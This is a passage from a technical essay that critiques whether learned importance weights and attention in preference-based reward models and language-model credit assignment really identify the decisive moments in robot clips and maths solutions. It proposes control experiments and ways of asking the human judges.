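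The Preference Transformer's results on walking and hopping robots are a better argument for the weights. With human labels, it averaged 84, compared with 62 and 71 for the baselines. With scripted labels, it averaged 80, compared with 80 and 86. It beat the baselines only when people did the judging, as one would expect if people weigh moments unequally and a scripted judge doesn't. But almost all of that advantage comes from Hopper, where the baselines' scores on one dataset had standard deviations of 30 and 41 points between runs. On the other robot, all three methods scored within six points of each other on each dataset.

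Other tasks don't show a consistent advantage. Gao and colleagues, who proposed the search-based weights, ran the Preference Transformer on eight robot-arm tasks with 200 preference labels each. It did better than the memoryless, unweighted reward model on two tasks and worse on six. They avoided the benchmark that includes AntMaze, citing Shin and colleagues' finding that policies can earn high returns there even when the reward is wrong. If so, a good score on AntMaze is poor evidence for the learned reward, and even poorer evidence for the importance weights, because the policy never used them.

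### Trading weight for reward

The labels constrain only each clip's score, which depends on weights multiplied by rewards. Here are two models of the same two-step clip.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model X, weight × reward | 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 | 0.2 × 5 = 1 | 1.8 |
| Model Y, weight × reward | 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 | 0.8 × 1.25 = 1 | 1.8 |

Models X and Y agree at every step and make the same prediction, but X gives the first step four times the weight of the second, and Y does the reverse. This difference would matter later because the policy trains on the rewards alone, without the weights. X's rewards would teach it to value the second step most, while Y's would teach it to value the first most.

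Reading the product of weight and reward instead doesn't avoid the problem. X and Y agree on the product, but the comparisons don't determine it either. Adding 100 to every reward raises every score by 100, because the weights add up to 1, so it changes no comparison. Under X, however, it raises the first step's product from 0.8 to 80.8 and the second's from 1 to 21, which reverses their order.

For a single clip, any set of positive weights will fit if the rewards change to compensate. Across many clips, the model's design can limit this compensation. If a reward depends only on the current step, the same step must get the same reward in every clip, so the rewards can't adjust to each clip separately.

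The Preference Transformer's rewards are much freer, because each one depends on the current step and everything before it. Let S_t be the score that a trained model gives to the first t steps of a clip. A second model could give every step equal weight and set its rewards to

r̂_t = t S_t − (t − 1) S_{t−1}

The average of the first t rewards is then S_t, so the second model makes the same predictions as the first for clips of every length. This scheme can fit even a judge who follows the peak-end rule, because each new reward can correct for all the earlier ones. If the network is flexible enough, no number of further comparisons could show that the weights are unequal.

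Real networks are less flexible than this. The Preference Transformer in these experiments had only one layer before the weighting layer, and ordinary training probably doesn't find such contrived rewards. But in that case, the position of a spike depends partly on the network and the training algorithm, not just on what people preferred. Fixing the weights before training, as the search-based method does, removes the trade-off.

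An easy test would be to train several models on the same labels from different random seeds and compare their weights. If the weights of equally accurate models spike at different moments, the labels don't determine where the spikes occur. Kim and colleagues trained their reward models with eight seeds. They report how much the policy scores varied but not whether the weight curves agreed.

### The dispute over attention

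Language model researchers have debated a similar question about attention. Jain and Wallace published *Attention is not Explanation* in 2019, and Wiegreffe and Pinter replied with *Attention is not not Explanation*. In *Beyond Uniform Credit*, Khandoga, Yuan and Sankarapu (2026) take from the debate that attention shows which inputs a model attends to, but that an intervention is needed to show which ones matter. Verma and Metcalf, whose Hindsight PRIOR method takes its importance values from attention, cite Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply among works that use attention to measure importance.

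There are strong reasons to doubt that the Preference Transformer's weights identify the decisive moments. Very different weights can produce the same predictions, as X and Y do. The attention layer's input for each step also already includes information from earlier steps. If the ant stumbles at step 30 and the network carries this information forward, the weight could spike at step 40. The network would have responded to the stumble, but anyone reading the curve would look for the event at step 40.

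The Preference Transformer's weights do show exactly how the model combined its rewards, because nothing comes between the weights and the score. In a typical language model, many more layers follow each attention layer and can change or cancel its effect. The Preference Transformer's weights are an exact account of its own calculation even though another network could have reached the same score with different weights.

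I think both sides are right, because they are defending different claims. The weights do describe the final step of the model's calculation, but showing that they identify the moment that swayed a person requires further evidence. Hindsight PRIOR's weights don't describe even that final step, because they come from the attention of a world model that takes no part in scoring clips.

### Checking the steps against a known reward

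In a simulator, researchers can compare what a model learned about each step with the truth. Early and colleagues did this for models trained only on the total reward of each trajectory. On their key-and-treasure task, a recurrent network that predicted only the total was over twenty times as accurate on totals as a network without memory, but the two networks had almost the same average error on individual steps, at 0.010 and 0.011.

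The same recurrent design also predicted totals best in a harder task, where a spacecraft had to land, stay on the pad for 50 steps, then take off and hover. But agents trained with it almost never earned any reward for hovering. Accurate predictions for whole trajectories therefore don't show that a model has credited the right steps, and neither does a Preference Transformer's accuracy on held-out comparisons.

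These models have no importance weights, but one could test such weights in the same way, using a simulated judge with known weights. The judge might, for example, count the last ten steps of a clip five times as much as the others. One would train a Preference Transformer on the judge's choices and check whether the model's learned weights rise at the end of the clip. Kim and colleagues used a scripted judge with equal weights, which would have allowed a simple version of this test, but they report only the policy scores.

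Verma and Metcalf could also have directly compared each step's share of the attention with its share of the true reward, because their labels came from a simulator that provides the true reward for every step. Their "reward recovery" measure instead divides the policy's performance during training by that of a policy trained on the true reward. By this measure, Hindsight PRIOR scored 0.66 on robot-arm tasks and 0.59 on walking and running tasks, compared with 0.56 and 0.48 for PEBBLE, the method it builds on. These are good results for the policies, which trained alongside the reward model, but they don't show that the attention fell on the right steps.

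Gao and colleagues compared learned rewards with true ones on a task where a robot arm unplugs a peg. They plotted how often each reward value occurred and measured the KL divergence between the true and learned distributions, which was 0.48 with search-based weights and 4.46 without weights. The unweighted model gave most steps a middling reward, although more than 40% of them had a true reward close to 0.

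This comparison ignores which steps receive which rewards. Shuffling the learned rewards among all the steps would leave the divergence at 0.48, even though the arm would then receive its highest rewards at random moments. Gao and colleagues also plot the rewards step by step for example clips from two other tasks, where the weighted model follows the true reward much more closely than the unweighted one. Computing the correlation over every step in the dataset would show whether those clips are typical. Even a high correlation would be evidence that the learned rewards are accurate, not that the weights identify the decisive moments, because the weights measure only how closely each step resembles an expert's.

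### Equal, random and inverted weights

Another way to test learned weights is to replace them with equal weights and see whether the results get worse. Verma and Metcalf did this by pushing every reward towards the clip's average. This did about as well as PEBBLE, or slightly better, and Hindsight PRIOR learned faster than either. Gao and colleagues also tried equal weights. With 200 labels, their search-based weights raised the success rate from 23% to 75% on a sweeping task, but only from 44% to 48% on a dial-turning task.

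So the unequal weights carry useful information, but the gain may not depend on marking exactly the right moments. Verma and Metcalf also tried a version meant to amplify the differences in attention, and it performed about the same as the original. Their formula rescales the attention to run from 0 to 1 and then applies the exponential, so the largest weight is always e, or about 2.7, times the smallest. If the original ratio was larger, the formula reduced the differences instead of amplifying them. A crude rule, such as giving more weight to later steps, might do as well, but neither paper tests one.

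Khandoga and colleagues used a fuller set of controls while training language models to solve school mathematics problems. Standard training gives every token in a solution the same credit. Their method hides one passage of the solution at a time, such as an equation, and measures how much the probability of the final answer drops. Passages get a larger weight in training, between 0.5 and 4, if hiding them causes a larger drop. The controls used equal weights, random weights, and inverted weights, which are largest for the passages with the smallest drops. The table gives the percentage of test problems solved, averaged over three seeds.

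| Language model | Measured weights | Equal | Random | Inverted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3, 1.7B | 84.3 | 83.4 | 82.5 | 81.9 |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 86.7 | 85.6 | 85.8 | 85.3 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 78.9 | 78.2 | 78.1 | 76.4 |

The measured weights did best and the inverted weights worst for all three models. The benefit does not seem to come from unequal weights of any kind, because the random and inverted weights should then have helped too. However, the differences are small, and the improvement over equal weights at the end of training was statistically significant only for Qwen2.5.

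Khandoga and colleagues conclude that their weights capture causal structure, but the weights may instead reflect passage length and equations. Longer passages tended to get larger weights, and chains of calculations were 11 times as common among the highest-weighted passages as among the lowest-weighted. Inverting the weights therefore also turns training away from long passages and equations. Giving every equation a high weight, without measuring its importance, would be an informative extra control.

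The method didn't help with programming problems, where the best result was 53.7% with measured weights and 54.2% with equal ones. Khandoga and colleagues suggest that many parts of a program have to be right at once, so no single part decides whether it works. They also admit that their software looks for arithmetic and misses features such as loops. Robot clips probably also differ in whether they have a decisive moment. An ant's fall can settle a comparison by itself, but there may be no such moment if one robot walks a little more smoothly than another for three seconds.

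### Removing a step

Hiding a passage is an intervention, so it avoids the main objection to attention, but it can still mislead. In one problem from *Beyond Uniform Credit*, the task is to find how many of 36 buffet dishes a man who avoids mango can eat. Hiding the calculation of a sixth of 36 had the largest effect, 806 on the paper's scale. Hiding the final subtraction, which produces the answer of 28, had the smallest effect, 102.

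Khandoga and colleagues explain that the subtraction is mechanical once the number of mango dishes is known. But the next line of the solution repeats the number 28, so hiding either line leaves the answer visible in the other. When two steps provide the same information, removing them one at a time makes both look unimportant. The same would happen with an ant that flips over and lies on its back for 40 steps. Removing only the flip would barely change the score, because the ant would still be upside down afterwards. Removing steps in groups would help show their importance.

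The third-largest effect, 387, came from hiding an opening line about breaking the problem down step by step, which contains no information about mangoes. Part of the effect may come from disruption, because the method replaces the hidden text with padding. Khandoga and colleagues acknowledge that padding never appeared in the middle of a text during the language model's original training. Cutting a step out of a robot clip would cause a similar problem, since the robot would seem to jump. Replacing the step with one from a similar clip would look more natural.

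The test also doesn't show which step changed the outcome. When it hides the calculation of a sixth of 36, it leaves in place the later line that adds the resulting 6 to the other mango dishes. To learn whether the calculation changed the outcome, the model would have to write the rest of the solution again. The equivalent for a robot is to return the simulator to the moment being tested, change the action and let the policy continue.

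Removing a step from a model's input also doesn't reveal what the person relied on, even if the model predicts the person well. Xie (2026), in *Better Behavioral Prediction, More Faithful Model Ablations?*, tested this with simulated people who repeatedly chose among four options with changing rewards. Xie had written the rule behind their choices, so he or she knew exactly how any change in the rewards would affect them. Xie trained networks to predict the choices, then replaced each simulated person's past rewards with another's.

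In one condition, the choices depended on past rewards and a little randomness. The replacement raised the true rule's average cross-entropy loss by 2.07, so the typical probability of the actual choice fell to about an eighth of its previous value. It raised the loss of the three kinds of network by only 0.46, 0.19 and 0.08. The network with the 0.19 increase had predicted the original choices almost as well as the true rule, with a loss of 0.39 compared with 0.36.

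The networks could do this because past choices also carry information about past rewards. Somebody who keeps choosing the same option has probably been doing well with it. When Xie trained the same kind of network without any rewards, its loss was still 0.48, far below the 1.39 expected from guessing. A reward model could use a similar shortcut. If a judge rejects a clip only because the ant fell, the model might predict the rejection from the ant's posture ten steps later. Removing the fall would then hardly change its prediction.

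### Asking the judges

The judges themselves could give the most direct evidence of what swayed them, but Kim and colleagues recorded only which clip they preferred. Verma and Metcalf acknowledge that different people may find different states important, and leave comparing the model's attention with people's to future work. They checked the model's attention by looking at examples, such as a video-game character's leap towards a rope, where it highlighted the point of take-off.

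Gao and colleagues tested their method with 200 human labels per task. It closed a box in 56% of attempts and swept an object into a hole in 70%, compared with 19% and 39% for the Preference Transformer. They think it did better because people judge by a few key states, which their weights identify. That may be true, but they didn't ask the judges which states those were, and the weights would be the same whatever the judges had answered.

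A better study would ask each judge to mark the moment that settled the choice before anyone looked at the weights. In a 100-step clip, the ten highest-weighted steps would include a randomly placed mark 10% of the time. The weights should do better than that, and better than simple rules such as picking the last ten steps or the ten with the fastest movement. Having a second judge mark the same clips would show how much agreement is realistic.

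People can be mistaken about their own reasons, so the moments they mark as decisive need checking too. The researchers could replace a marked moment, for example by rerunning the simulator so that the ant stays on its feet, then show the edited clip to new judges and give it to the reward model. If the new judges reach a different verdict from the original ones but the model's prediction doesn't change, the model has been relying on something else, even if its weights spike at the fall.
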